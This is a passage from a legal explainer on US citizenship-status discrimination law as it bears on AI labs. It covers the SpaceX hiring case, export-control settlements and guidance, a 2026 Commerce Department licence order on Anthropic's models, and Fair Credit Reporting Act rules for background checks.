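Export-control rules restrict what a company may share, so they would not bar it from hiring even a foreign person. The Justice Department argued that neither the ITAR nor the EAR contains hiring restrictions, so neither can trigger the legal-requirement exception. It did not need such a broad argument to win this case, because everyone whom section 1324b protects from citizenship-status discrimination is also a U.S. person. The deemed-export rules should therefore never require an employer to reject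 one of them.

SpaceX works for defence and intelligence agencies, and some of their contracts may require citizens, which might have justified restricting particular jobs. But SpaceX did not identify such a clause in its filing, and a citizens-only clause would also have excluded the green-card holders whom it readily hired. To justify the policy it announced, SpaceX would have needed contracts that admitted green-card holders, excluded refugees and asylees, and applied to the whole workforce. The department alleged that no contract provision justified the practice.

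SpaceX had a better practical point about verification, because applicants do misunderstand their own status. Someone still waiting for a decision on an asylum claim might choose "asylee" on a form. But SpaceX already checked workers' documents to confirm that they were U.S. persons, and it could have checked an asylee's papers the same way it checked a green card. Some applicants' mistakes did not entitle it to reject others whose status was genuine.

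Musk made a related error in February 2025, when he complained that the law made it illegal both to hire asylum seekers and to refuse to hire them. Asylum seekers are still waiting for a decision on their claims. The lawsuit concerned people the government had already granted protection, and SpaceX could lawfully hire them and show them its rocket data.

SpaceX may sincerely have believed it was obeying the law, but this would not have been a defence. Hogan Lovells' *DOJ enforcement of U.S. export controls compliance* (2024) warns that employers can face civil penalties even if they were trying to comply with export rules. The government therefore had a much stronger legal argument about the restriction than SpaceX did. It still had to prove how far recruiters had applied the restriction, how many applicants they had rejected because of it, and which of those were qualified.

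### The constitutional challenge

Section 1324b cases go to administrative law judges in the Office of the Chief Administrative Hearing Officer (OCAHO), which is part of the Justice Department. In September 2023 SpaceX sued Carol Bell, the judge assigned to its case, along with her superiors, in a federal court in Texas. It argued that the proceedings were unconstitutional whether or not it had discriminated, for four reasons:

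- **Appointment.** The Constitution requires the President to nominate, and the Senate to confirm, senior executive officers. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court found a similar problem with patent judges, because no superior in the executive branch could review their decisions. Section 1324b makes a judge's order final unless someone appeals to a court. Bell had been appointed by the Attorney General without Senate confirmation.
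- **Removal.** The Attorney General can dismiss such a judge only for good cause, as determined by the Merit Systems Protection Board. The statute also limits the President's power to remove the board's members. SpaceX argued that these two layers of protection left the President with too little control.
- **Ordinary courts.** The government was seeking fines and back pay, which SpaceX said only an independent federal court could award.
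- **Jury trial.** For similar reasons, SpaceX claimed a right to a jury, which OCAHO does not offer.

On 12 October 2023, while the suit was pending, the Justice Department tried to fix the appointment problem by issuing an interim rule that let the Attorney General review decisions in section 1324b cases. SpaceX replied that a regulation cannot rewrite a statute. The neighbouring sections, 1324a and 1324c, expressly provide for review within the department, so SpaceX argued that Congress had deliberately left it out of section 1324b.

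On 8 November Judge Rolando Olvera halted the proceedings. JURIST's *US federal court blocks DOJ proceedings against SpaceX* explains that he based his decision on the Attorney General's lack of power to review the judges' decisions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp v. Bell* records that he refused an injunction on SpaceX's other claims. He reasoned that a court could strike out any unlawful limits on removing judges and leave the rest of the system in place, and he thought SpaceX was unlikely to win its argument for a jury. He did not decide whether SpaceX had broken the hiring law.

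Both sides asked for a final judgment in 2024, but the court had not ruled when the government requested a pause on 19 January 2025, the day before President Trump's inauguration. On 20 February, the government asked Olvera to lift the injunction just long enough for the government to drop the hiring case. Bell dismissed that case with prejudice on 24 February, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, and Olvera dismissed SpaceX's own suit as moot on 3 March.

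JURIST's *US DOJ seeks to drop lawsuit accusing SpaceX of immigrant discrimination* notes that the department gave no public reason for seeking to drop the case. Musk was then advising Trump. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Seeks to Drop SpaceX Anti-Immigrant Hiring Accusations* (2025) also reports that on the day of the motion, the department's chief of staff called administrative judges' protection from removal unconstitutional. Either fact might explain the decision, but neither is evidence that officials had changed their view of refugees' rights under export law. Nine months later, IER reached its settlement with Jonal Laboratories over the same restriction.

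### What the case leaves as precedent

Because Bell dismissed the case with prejudice, the Justice Department cannot bring the same claims against SpaceX again. But no judge decided whether SpaceX discriminated or whether the legal-requirement exception covered its policy. Other employers therefore cannot treat the dismissal as approval of similar rules, and SpaceX could face a new case if it resumed the practice.

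Olvera's injunction ended with the lawsuit. Others can still cite his opinion, but a trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts, and he found only that SpaceX was likely to succeed on the appointment question. An employer in Texas that wants to stop an OCAHO case could ask another judge to follow his reasoning, but it would have to address the 2023 rule on Attorney General review, which SpaceX had asked Olvera to strike down before the case became moot.

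Walmart brought a similar challenge in Georgia, after immigration officials sought $24.2 million for alleged errors in its records of employees' right to work. A trial judge blocked the OCAHO proceedings, but the Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision in *Walmart, Inc. v. Chief Administrative Law Judge* (2025). The appeals court, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, held that OCAHO judges' protection against removal is constitutional. It reasoned that the judges only decide cases, that "good cause" for dismissal is a low bar, and that the Attorney General can review their orders. An order published by the Justice Department shows that OCAHO then resumed Walmart's cases.

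The Eleventh Circuit included section 1324b cases when it described the Attorney General's powers. That is unhelpful to employers who want to reuse SpaceX's appointment argument, but it does not settle the issue, because Walmart had not challenged the judge's appointment and its cases arose under section 1324a, which itself provides for review.

Courts disagree more sharply about protections against removal. In August 2025 SpaceX and other companies won a Fifth Circuit ruling that similar protections for judges at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) were probably unconstitutional, according to Hiller's *Fifth Circuit Upholds Injunction Because NLRB Structure Is Likely Unconstitutional*. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Keeps Labor Board Case Frozen With Fifth Circuit Win* reports that a partial dissent argued the majority had departed from three other appeals courts by not requiring employers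 to show that the protections had harmed them. The Justice Department stopped defending these protections in 2025, although it still argues that courts should strike them down without halting the proceedings.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not limit the President's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled a 1935 precedent. According to HR Dive, the Court did not decide whether Congress can protect judges outside the ordinary federal courts from removal. If the Court later ended that protection for OCAHO judges, the most likely result is that they would be easier to dismiss, but employers would still have to answer complaints before them.

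The argument about ordinary courts could have larger consequences. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission had to seek civil penalties for fraud in a federal court with a jury. It left an exception for "public rights", which covers matters such as tariffs and immigration, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Justices to Review DOL Agency Judges’ Power Over Work Visas*. The farm company Sun Valley Orchards is contesting about half a million dollars in penalties that the Labor Department imposed under a farm-worker visa programme. The justices seemed divided at the hearing on 10 November 2026, according to NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026), and had not ruled by early December.

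The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards* lists two questions before the Court: whether the Constitution prevents the Labor Department from deciding these cases, and whether the visa statute allows it to. A ruling based only on the visa statute should not affect section 1324b, which expressly sends cases to administrative judges, but a constitutional ruling for the farm might. The government would defend OCAHO as part of the immigration system, and employers would reply that a claim for lost wages is an ordinary employment dispute.

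None of these challenges would make a citizens-only rule lawful. An employer that won could delay a case or force the government to bring it elsewhere, possibly under a new statute. The San Francisco lab with the five candidates is in the Ninth Circuit, so the Fifth and Eleventh Circuit rulings don't bind the courts there. A rejected applicant could also avoid OCAHO by suing in federal court under Section 1981.

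### General Motors and other settlements

General Motors (GM) made a different mistake from SpaceX. It was willing to hire green-card holders, but until at least September 2021 it required them to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. The Justice Department determined that this requirement was a discriminatory barrier. GM did not need the passport to comply with export controls, because a green card shows that its holder is a U.S. person, whatever their nationality.

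From July 2019 to May 2021, GM also combined its export check with the check on new employees' right to work, so it demanded particular documents from non-citizens who should have been free to choose which ones to show. In April 2023 it agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties, separate the two checks, stop requiring foreign passports from green-card holders, train its staff and accept monitoring.

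Most of the other cases concerned restrictions like SpaceX's. The law firm Clifford Chance staffed a document-review project with US citizens only and excluded Americans with dual citizenship, even though they are still US persons. The business-jet maker Honda Aircraft and the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne advertised jobs with citizenship restrictions that export rules did not require. All three agreed to train staff and change their practices.

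| Employer | Year | Practice | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford Chance | 2018 | Citizens-only staffing, with dual citizens excluded | $132,000 |
| Honda Aircraft | 2019 | Citizenship restrictions in job postings | About $45,000 |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2021 | Mechanics' jobs limited to citizens | About $37,000 |
| Aero Precision | 2022 | Non-citizens screened out | None |
| General Motors | 2023 | Foreign passports demanded; export and right-to-work checks combined | $365,000 |
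| Georgia Tech | 2023 | Student recruiting platform that blocked some U.S. persons | $500,000 |

Aero Precision, a firearms manufacturer, paid no penalty but had to train its staff and review its policies, according to Hogan Lovells. In May 2023 the staffing company American CyberSystems settled over job advertisements for work with controlled information. Like SpaceX, it had accepted citizens and green-card holders but excluded refugees and asylees. It agreed to pay a penalty, train its recruiters and review its policies.

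Georgia Tech's case spread to companies that had paid to advertise on its recruiting platform, where the questions could prevent some U.S. persons from applying. More than 30 of these employers also settled, paying over $2.5 million in total, or roughly $80,000 each. Georgia Tech must now ask every employer whether a posting restricts applicants by citizenship or immigration status. An employer that answers yes must quote the contract or cite the law that requires the restriction. AI labs recruit heavily at universities, so they may face this question even if IER never investigates them.

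Settlements do not set legal precedent, and employers sometimes pay to avoid the cost of a dispute. But these agreements span the Biden and first Trump administrations and rest on a consistent reading of the exception. The sums are small compared with the multimillion-dollar settlements over recruitment for green-card sponsorship, including OpenAI's.

### IER's guidance on export checks

The Justice Department published a fact sheet for employers alongside the GM settlement in April 2023 and revised it in March 2024. The revised fact sheet, *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), treats three tasks as separate: choosing whom to hire, checking that a new employee may work in the United States, and deciding whether the employer needs permission to share controlled information with that person.

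Employers should not cite the ITAR or the EAR as a reason to limit a job to particular citizenships or immigration statuses. Recruiters who discuss export rules with candidates should make clear that the term "U.S. persons" includes more than citizens.

Employees choose which documents to present for Form I-9, so the right-to-work check often does not reveal whether someone is a U.S. person. An employer that asks for proof of asylum while completing the form may appear to be demanding extra documents from a non-citizen.

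The Justice Department therefore advises employers to run the export check as a separate process:

1. Limit it to workers whose positions involve controlled items.
2. Explain that the purpose is to find out whether the employer needs export authorisation.
3. Accept the worker's I-9 documents under the normal rules, and ask for proof of status separately.
4. Store copies of export documents away from the I-9 records, and write nothing about export control on the form.
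5. Train the people who handle hiring and onboarding to keep the processes apart.

The guidance does not specify exactly when employers should ask about export status. SpaceX asked on the application form and let recruiters see the answers, so they could easily reject people on that basis. An employer can reduce this risk by waiting until it has made an offer, or by sending the answers to a compliance team that takes no part in hiring. If a job consists mainly of controlled work, the employer may need to know earlier whether it has time to obtain a licence.

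The fact sheet is still in use as of 2026, although the department has archived the press release that announced it. In January, according to the Justice Department, IER dismissed a charge against a Florida staffing company that had committed to using the fact sheet to train staff who handle I-9 documents. In February, IER closed a case against a Virginia IT services company that had promised not to limit jobs by citizenship without proper justification. The fact sheet is not a regulation, so a judge would apply the statute itself. It covers only federal immigration law, so an employer that follows it could still violate Title VII, Section 1981 or state law.

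### How to word a job posting

SpaceX changed its job advertisements after the government sued. JURIST quotes a later version that accepts citizens and nationals, green-card holders, refugees, asylees, and anyone eligible for the necessary State Department authorisation. The new wording corrects the main error and no longer excludes foreign persons automatically. But it still presents export status as a condition for applicants, which the fact sheet advises against.

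If recruiters understood the term, a posting for "U.S. persons only" would exclude visa holders but nobody whom section 1324b protects from citizenship-status discrimination. But JD Supra's *Anti-Discrimination Concerns in Light of U.S. Export Control Compliance Requirements* warns that the Justice Department considers such blanket rules too broad. Mondaq's *Guide to Complying with US Export Control and Immigration and Anti-Discrimination Laws* suggests inviting everyone with US work authorisation to apply.

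Suppose that the San Francisco lab's engineer will also run some weapons-related evaluations. An unlawful advertisement might read:

> This role involves export-controlled technology. US law requires applicants to be US citizens or green-card holders.

The Afghan asylee could see this advertisement and not apply. If the asylee applied anyway and the lab rejected them on that ground, the lab could not use the legal-requirement exception, because export law does not require the restriction. Removing the reference to US law would make the advertisement less misleading but would not make the restriction lawful.

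A lawful version could read:

> We consider all qualified applicants who are authorised to work in the United States. Some duties may involve export-controlled information. After making an offer, we may ask for proof of citizenship or immigration status, but only to decide whether we need government permission to share that information with you. We do not need permission for US citizens or nationals, permanent residents, refugees or asylees.

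The lab would then have to follow its own wording. If recruiters privately discarded applications from asylees, the careful advertisement would not protect it.

A citizens-only advertisement can also be lawful if a government contract requires it:

> US citizenship is required because this position is assigned solely to federal contract [number], and clause [number] limits the work to US citizens.

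The lab should check the clause before publishing the advertisement and use this wording only for jobs on that contract.

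## The 2026 order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed controls that, for two weeks, required Anthropic to get a licence before letting some of its own engineers use its newest models. This was a real legal restriction, unlike the one SpaceX had wrongly attributed to export law. The department withdrew the controls before any court ruled on them, but they are still the best guide to what a lab may do to its staff when the government tells it to keep foreign nationals away from a model.

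### From the first letter to the withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations access to Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software. In the second week of June it released Fable 5 to the public. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with some safeguards removed in Mythos 5.

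Amazon researchers then reported a way around Fable's safeguards. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

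At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The department had mostly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign destination or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He warned of civil and criminal penalties. A person close to the company told the *Financial Times* that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

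The letter did not stop Americans in the United States from using the models, but Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at such short notice, so it turned both models off for all of them. It also had to block its foreign staff from using them. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor warned that a control of this kind might lock out the researchers who could fix the problem.

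Lutnick eased the controls in a second letter on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to "Anthropic's foreign national employees", or to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The restrictions stayed in place for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. For four days, a Canadian researcher at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 without a licence but not Fable 5.

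On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports. Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic brought Fable back with new filters to block more cybersecurity tasks.

### The two legal grounds

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item.

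Export lawyers called this use of the provisions novel, partly because Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, whereas the 2025 rule on AI had covered model weights. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not identify any controlled item for which the models were necessary in this way.

He also treated using a model over the internet as an export, despite BIS's earlier advisory opinions on remote use of software. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power.

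Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a model's user with someone who receives object code. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government's best reply is that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this.

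The order was also unusually broad. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person, regardless of nationality or occupation. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for basing such a broad restriction on that concern.

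These objections are much weaker for employees who handle weights, because those employees can copy the model itself, and both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay regard weights as the part of a model that export law fits best. Although the 2025 control on weights was rescinded, BIS can still apply section 744.22 to any item subject to the EAR, including items with no specific entry on the control list. The government's legal case was therefore strongest against a lab's own foreign researchers, especially those who could download Fable's weights rather than only query it, and weakest against ordinary customers.

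### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion argued that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and also relied on a limit in a separate sanctions law that protects the exchange of "informational materials".

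Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after the government lifted the controls. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question no court answered.

A victory for Legion might not have helped Anthropic's foreign staff. Legion's developers used Fable remotely, so a judge could have ruled for them by finding that remote use is not an export, without deciding whether an employer needs a licence to give a foreign engineer the model's weights.

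### Foreign persons and foreign nationals

Lutnick's operative sentence on 12 June used the term "foreign person", which the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define. Anthropic's statement and most of the press used "foreign national", and Fortune (2026) described the affected staff as "non-citizen employees". These three terms cover different groups of workers.

| Worker in the United States | "Foreign person" under the EAR | "Foreign national" in ordinary usage |
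|---|---|---|
| Naturalised US citizen | No | No |
| Green-card holder | No | Yes |
| Refugee or asylee | No | Yes |
| Person with a pending asylum claim | Yes | Yes |
| Holder of a work or student visa | Yes | Yes |

Green-card holders, refugees and asylees at Anthropic's San Francisco offices therefore needed no licence. Rozenshtein, however, described the affected employees as those who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and the Harvard Law Review essay summarised the EAR definition in much the same way. Both leave out refugees and asylees, which is the mistake SpaceX made.

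In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick himself used the term "foreign national employees". He was lifting a licence requirement that applied only to foreign persons, so the looser term probably made no practical difference. In an internal memo, however, it could lead a manager to cut off a Syrian asylee's access even though the order had never covered that person.

The letter also restricted exports by destination. On the department's reading, an American working from London would have needed a licence too, because giving the model to someone in Britain was an export to Britain. A lab can comply with that part of such an order by checking where employees are, without asking about their citizenship.

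The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could comply with the order. An employer needs less information about its staff. It can ask whether an employee falls into any of the U.S.-person categories, and the employee has to name a country, for the licence application, only if the answer is no.

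### Whether a letter to one company counts as law

The legal-requirement exception covers what an employer must do "in order to comply with law, regulation, or executive order", and an is-informed letter is hard to fit into that list. Congress did not enact it, and the President did not sign it. It applies to one company, and BIS neither publishes it nor invites comments first. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that such letters also do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

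The better argument is that a lab that obeys the letter is acting "in order to comply with" a regulation, even if the letter is not one. Section 744.22(b) is a published regulation, and it allows BIS to create a licence requirement by notifying one company. If that company then exports without a licence, it violates the regulation and can face penalties under the Act. No judge has ruled on this argument.

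A rejected worker might argue that BIS exceeded its authority and that no valid law required the restriction, but a judge would probably treat the Secretary's instruction as binding until the department withdrew it or a court set it aside. Unlike SpaceX, which had misread public rules, Anthropic had a direct instruction from the responsible Secretary and a threat of prosecution.

Every protected individual is also a U.S. person, so a letter limited to foreign persons never requires a lab to reject one. A lab that reads such a letter correctly therefore seldom needs the exception. A lab that goes further and rejects green-card holders or asylees cannot use the exception, because the letter did not require those rejections.

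The legal status of a letter would matter much more if BIS ordered a lab to admit only US citizens. The lab would then have to exclude protected individuals and would need the exception to defend itself. Such an order would also be easier to challenge, because a release inside the United States is a deemed export only if the recipient is a foreign person.

### Access, hiring and dismissal

Lutnick's letter restricted what Anthropic could release and did not mention employment. Anthropic's older models remained available to everyone, so a foreign engineer could still do any work that did not involve Mythos or Fable. The company could also apply for a licence covering that engineer.

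An employer that receives such a letter has to withdraw foreign persons' access immediately, but it has much less reason to dismiss them. The controls kept Anthropic's foreign staff from Mythos 5 for 14 days and from Fable 5 for 18. A worker dismissed from an H-1B job normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. If Anthropic had dismissed such a worker on 13 June, the legal reason for the dismissal would have ended while the worker was still looking for a new job.

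Leaving H-1B workers idle also costs money, because Labor Department rules generally require an employer to keep paying them until it properly ends their employment. Reassignment is therefore usually cheaper and easier to defend. The case for dismissal is stronger if the controls last for months, officials refuse a licence and the lab has no other suitable work.

Hiring is somewhat different, because a lab may need someone who can start immediately. If the job is mainly work on the restricted model, a candidate who needs a licence may be unable to do it for a month or more. Section 1324b lets the lab reject a visa holder for that reason even without the letter, so the letter matters mainly as a defence under other laws.

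### Claims by an excluded visa holder

Suppose a lab obeys a letter like the one Anthropic received and bars a Brazilian engineer on a work visa from its newest model, but keeps the engineer on full pay. As a visa holder, the engineer has no claim under section 1324b. A Title VII claim would also be weak after *Espinoza*, because the lab has barred foreign persons of every nationality.

The engineer could claim alienage discrimination under Section 1981, at least in the Ninth Circuit. The lab would reply that federal export law required it to withhold access, and that Section 1981, a general statute on private contracts, does not oblige it to commit an offence. That defence should succeed against a claim over the loss of access. It would be weaker if the lab also dismissed every visa holder, because the letter did not require dismissals and left the lab free to seek licences or assign other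 work.

California's regulation on immigration status makes an exception for what federal immigration law requires. Export law is a separate body of law, so the exception, read literally, would not cover an is-informed letter. But a state cannot require a company to do what valid federal law forbids, so the lab could still defend withholding access. It would have more trouble defending a refusal to hire, since the letter did not forbid hiring.

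The licence process creates a further risk of discrimination claims, because the lab chooses which employees to seek licences for. If it applied for licences for its British and Canadian staff but dismissed its Chinese staff, the Chinese employees could argue under Title VII that the lab, not the government, had treated them differently because of their national origin. The lab would need evidence that officials were likely to refuse licences for the Chinese staff, such as written advice from BIS. It could not cite Lutnick's letter to justify the difference, because the letter treated all foreign persons alike.

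An excluded engineer might prefer to sue the government. Section 1981 would not support a claim against the Commerce Department, because it covers only discrimination by private parties and states. A constitutional claim is possible. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a Civil Service Commission rule that kept most non-citizens out of federal jobs, partly because the commission was not responsible for foreign policy. The Commerce Department would have a stronger defense, because Congress made it responsible for national-security export controls. The engineer could instead argue, as Legion did, that the department had exceeded its statutory powers.

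The order could also have affected employees of Anthropic's customers. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which foreign nationals could reach the two models, including through tools that passed requests to them automatically. A bank that responded by removing every non-citizen from its coding tools would have gone beyond the order. Its green-card holders could have brought a Section 1981 claim if losing the tools had harmed their terms of employment, and the bank could not have argued in its defense that the government had required the removal.

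### The reported plan to bar foreign employees

The June letter revived a fear at other labs. The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* covered the possibility of a wider crackdown on foreign AI talent. According to Just Security's account of that reporting, administration officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models. Industry objections kept this proposal out of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June.

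According to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the same reporting, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The public accounts rest on one outlet's reporting and do not establish how far the idea got or whether "foreign employees" would have included green-card holders.

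By early December 2026 no published order or rule had adopted it. The June executive order set up a voluntary review of new models and expressly created no mandatory licensing, as HSF Kramer notes. Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, and that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. The main rule since then, the interim final rule of November 2026, concerns AI chips, as Dille (2026) reports in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. Is-informed letters are private, so another lab could have received one without any public record.

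If officials returned to the idea, the form they chose would largely determine what labs could do. A request from an official, however senior, would give a lab no defence under section 1324b. Another letter about foreign persons would restrict visa holders but not green-card holders or asylees. An executive order that validly barred all non-citizens from frontier models would fall within the exception's wording, so a lab could rely on it to exclude protected individuals from jobs that required access. Opponents would then have to challenge the President's authority to issue the order. The President needs a power granted by Congress or the Constitution to regulate private employers by order.

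### The five candidates under a similar letter

The June letters bound only Anthropic, so the San Francisco lab could not have cited them even while they were in force. The Irish Times noted that the freeze did not extend to OpenAI, whose models had shown comparable capabilities. Suppose instead that BIS sends the San Francisco lab a letter with the same terms about its own newest model while the five candidates are applying.

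The naturalised citizen, the Saudi green-card holder and the Afghan asylee could all start work in San Francisco without a licence, so the lab could not cite the letter as a reason to reject any of them.

The Canadian and the Chinese citizen would both need licences because the letter would apply to every foreign nationality. The job involves being able to copy the model's weights, so neither could do its central task until BIS approved a licence. The lab could reject both for that reason with little risk under section 1324b, though some doubt would remain under California's regulation. It could also hire either to work on older models while an application was pending.

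It would be riskier for the lab to wait for the Canadian's licence but not the Chinese citizen's, and it would need a reason based on the licensing process. It might have one, because the regulation Lutnick cited is aimed at military intelligence in China, among other countries, and officials might well examine a release to a Chinese citizen more closely. The lab should ask BIS or apply for both licences before relying on that prediction. If BIS withdrew the letter 18 days later while the post was still vacant, the lab would have to stop rejecting anyone because they needed a licence.

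## Background reports bought from outside firms

A lab that is barred from judging applicants by nationality has to look at their individual ties and conduct, and it may pay an outside firm to do the research. The firm's report usually falls under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). Congress passed the act in 1970 mainly with credit bureaus in mind, but it also covers employment. California has its own, stricter statute. Both laws give applicants rights to see what the firm wrote about them. A former CIA officer has told the Senate that the California law in effect prevents companies from running counterintelligence checks.

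### What counts as a consumer report

Under the U.S. Code, a consumer report is any communication from a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's credit, "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", if someone uses it or expects to use it to decide on matters such as employment. It need not contain credit data. A memo on an applicant's business partners abroad qualifies, as does a phone call from an investigator reporting the same findings.

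Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer reporting agency is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information on people to supply consumer reports to others, whether for a fee or "on a cooperative nonprofit basis". This definition covers corporate-intelligence firms as well as credit bureaus. It would probably also cover a nonprofit clearinghouse that several labs set up to pool their vetting files. One lab may still tell another about its own dealings with a former employee, because the Act excludes reports limited to the sender's own "transactions or experiences" with the person.

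An investigative consumer report is one that draws on interviews with neighbours, friends, associates or other acquaintances about the person's character or way of life. A report on an applicant's foreign ties is investigative if the firm calls former colleagues, but an ordinary consumer report if the firm uses only company registers and published papers.

The Act also covers reports on current staff, since "employment purposes" include promotion, reassignment and retention. An adverse action is any employment decision that harms a current or prospective employee. A lab that buys a report on an engineer and withholds access to model weights because of it has probably taken an adverse action, even though section 1324b does not cover that decision.

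### Research by the lab's own staff

The FCRA's requirements don't apply if the lab's own security team reads an applicant's papers, searches a foreign company register and calls references, because no agency has supplied a report. *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), the law firm Seyfarth's guide to California employment law, confirms that the FCRA applies only when an employer uses a consumer reporting agency. The team therefore needs no consent form under the FCRA, though discrimination law still limits how it may use the findings.

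The lab loses this freedom if its team buys a report from a commercial background-check service. A small lab may have little choice but to buy one, since few companies employ people who can search court records in Chinese or Farsi.

### The federal steps in order

The main duties come from the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, with further rules for reports based on interviews.

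1. **Disclosure.** Before ordering a report, the lab tells the person in writing that it may obtain one for employment purposes. The document must consist "solely of the disclosure". The Ninth Circuit held in *Walker v. Fred Meyer* (2020) that any extraneous information breaks this rule.
2. **Authorisation.** The person gives written permission, which may be on the same document.
3. **Certification.** The lab certifies to the agency that it has taken these steps, will follow the rules on adverse actions, and will not use the report to violate equal-opportunity law.
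4. **Notice of interviews.** If the report is investigative, the lab must disclose this in writing within three days of first requesting it. On written request, the lab must also describe the nature and scope of the investigation, normally within five days.
5. **Notice before an adverse action.** If the lab is inclined to reject the person even partly because of the report, it first sends a copy and a written description of the person's rights.
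6. **A chance to dispute.** The person can challenge the report with the agency, which normally has 30 days to reinvestigate. The Act does not say how long the employer must wait before deciding. Many employers wait five business days, and the Act does not require them to hold the job open until the agency finishes.
7. **Final notice.** After deciding, the lab tells the person about the adverse action and how to contact the agency. It explains that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. It also explains the right to dispute the report and to request a free copy within 60 days. The U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes* and the provisions after it set out this step.

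The agency also has duties under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of investigative consumer reports* and the section that follows it. It must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". If an acquaintance makes a damaging statement in an interview, the agency must try to confirm it with someone who has independent knowledge, unless the acquaintance is the best possible source. It may not reuse damaging interview material more than three months old in a later report without verifying it again. It also may not make an inquiry for an investigative report if equal-opportunity law would forbid the employer to make it, so a lab cannot avoid discrimination law by having an agency ask the questions.

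### Old information and damages

Agencies generally may not report arrests, civil suits or other adverse information more than seven years old, or bankruptcies more than ten years old. They may report convictions of any age. Under the U.S. Code, these limits do not apply to jobs that pay $75,000 a year or more. Congress set that figure in 1996 and has not raised it, so federal law rarely limits how old the information in a report about an AI engineer may be.

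A person who proves a wilful violation can recover actual losses or between $100 and $1,000, plus punitive damages and legal fees, according to the U.S. Code's *Civil liability for willful noncompliance*. For negligence, the U.S. Code's *Civil liability for negligent noncompliance* allows only actual losses and legal fees. One applicant's claim may therefore be small, and employers face a greater risk from a class action over a defective form they gave every applicant.

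### Investigations of suspected misconduct

An employer that suspects an engineer of copying weights would not want to ask permission before hiring an investigator. The FCRA therefore excludes a report from the ordinary rules if it meets three conditions:

- the firm makes it to an employer in connection with an investigation of suspected misconduct relating to employment, or of compliance with the law, a self-regulatory body's rules or "any preexisting written policies of the employer";
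- its purpose is not to investigate the person's credit;
- it goes only to the employer or its agent, to government bodies, to a self-regulatory body with authority over the employer, or to others whom the law requires.

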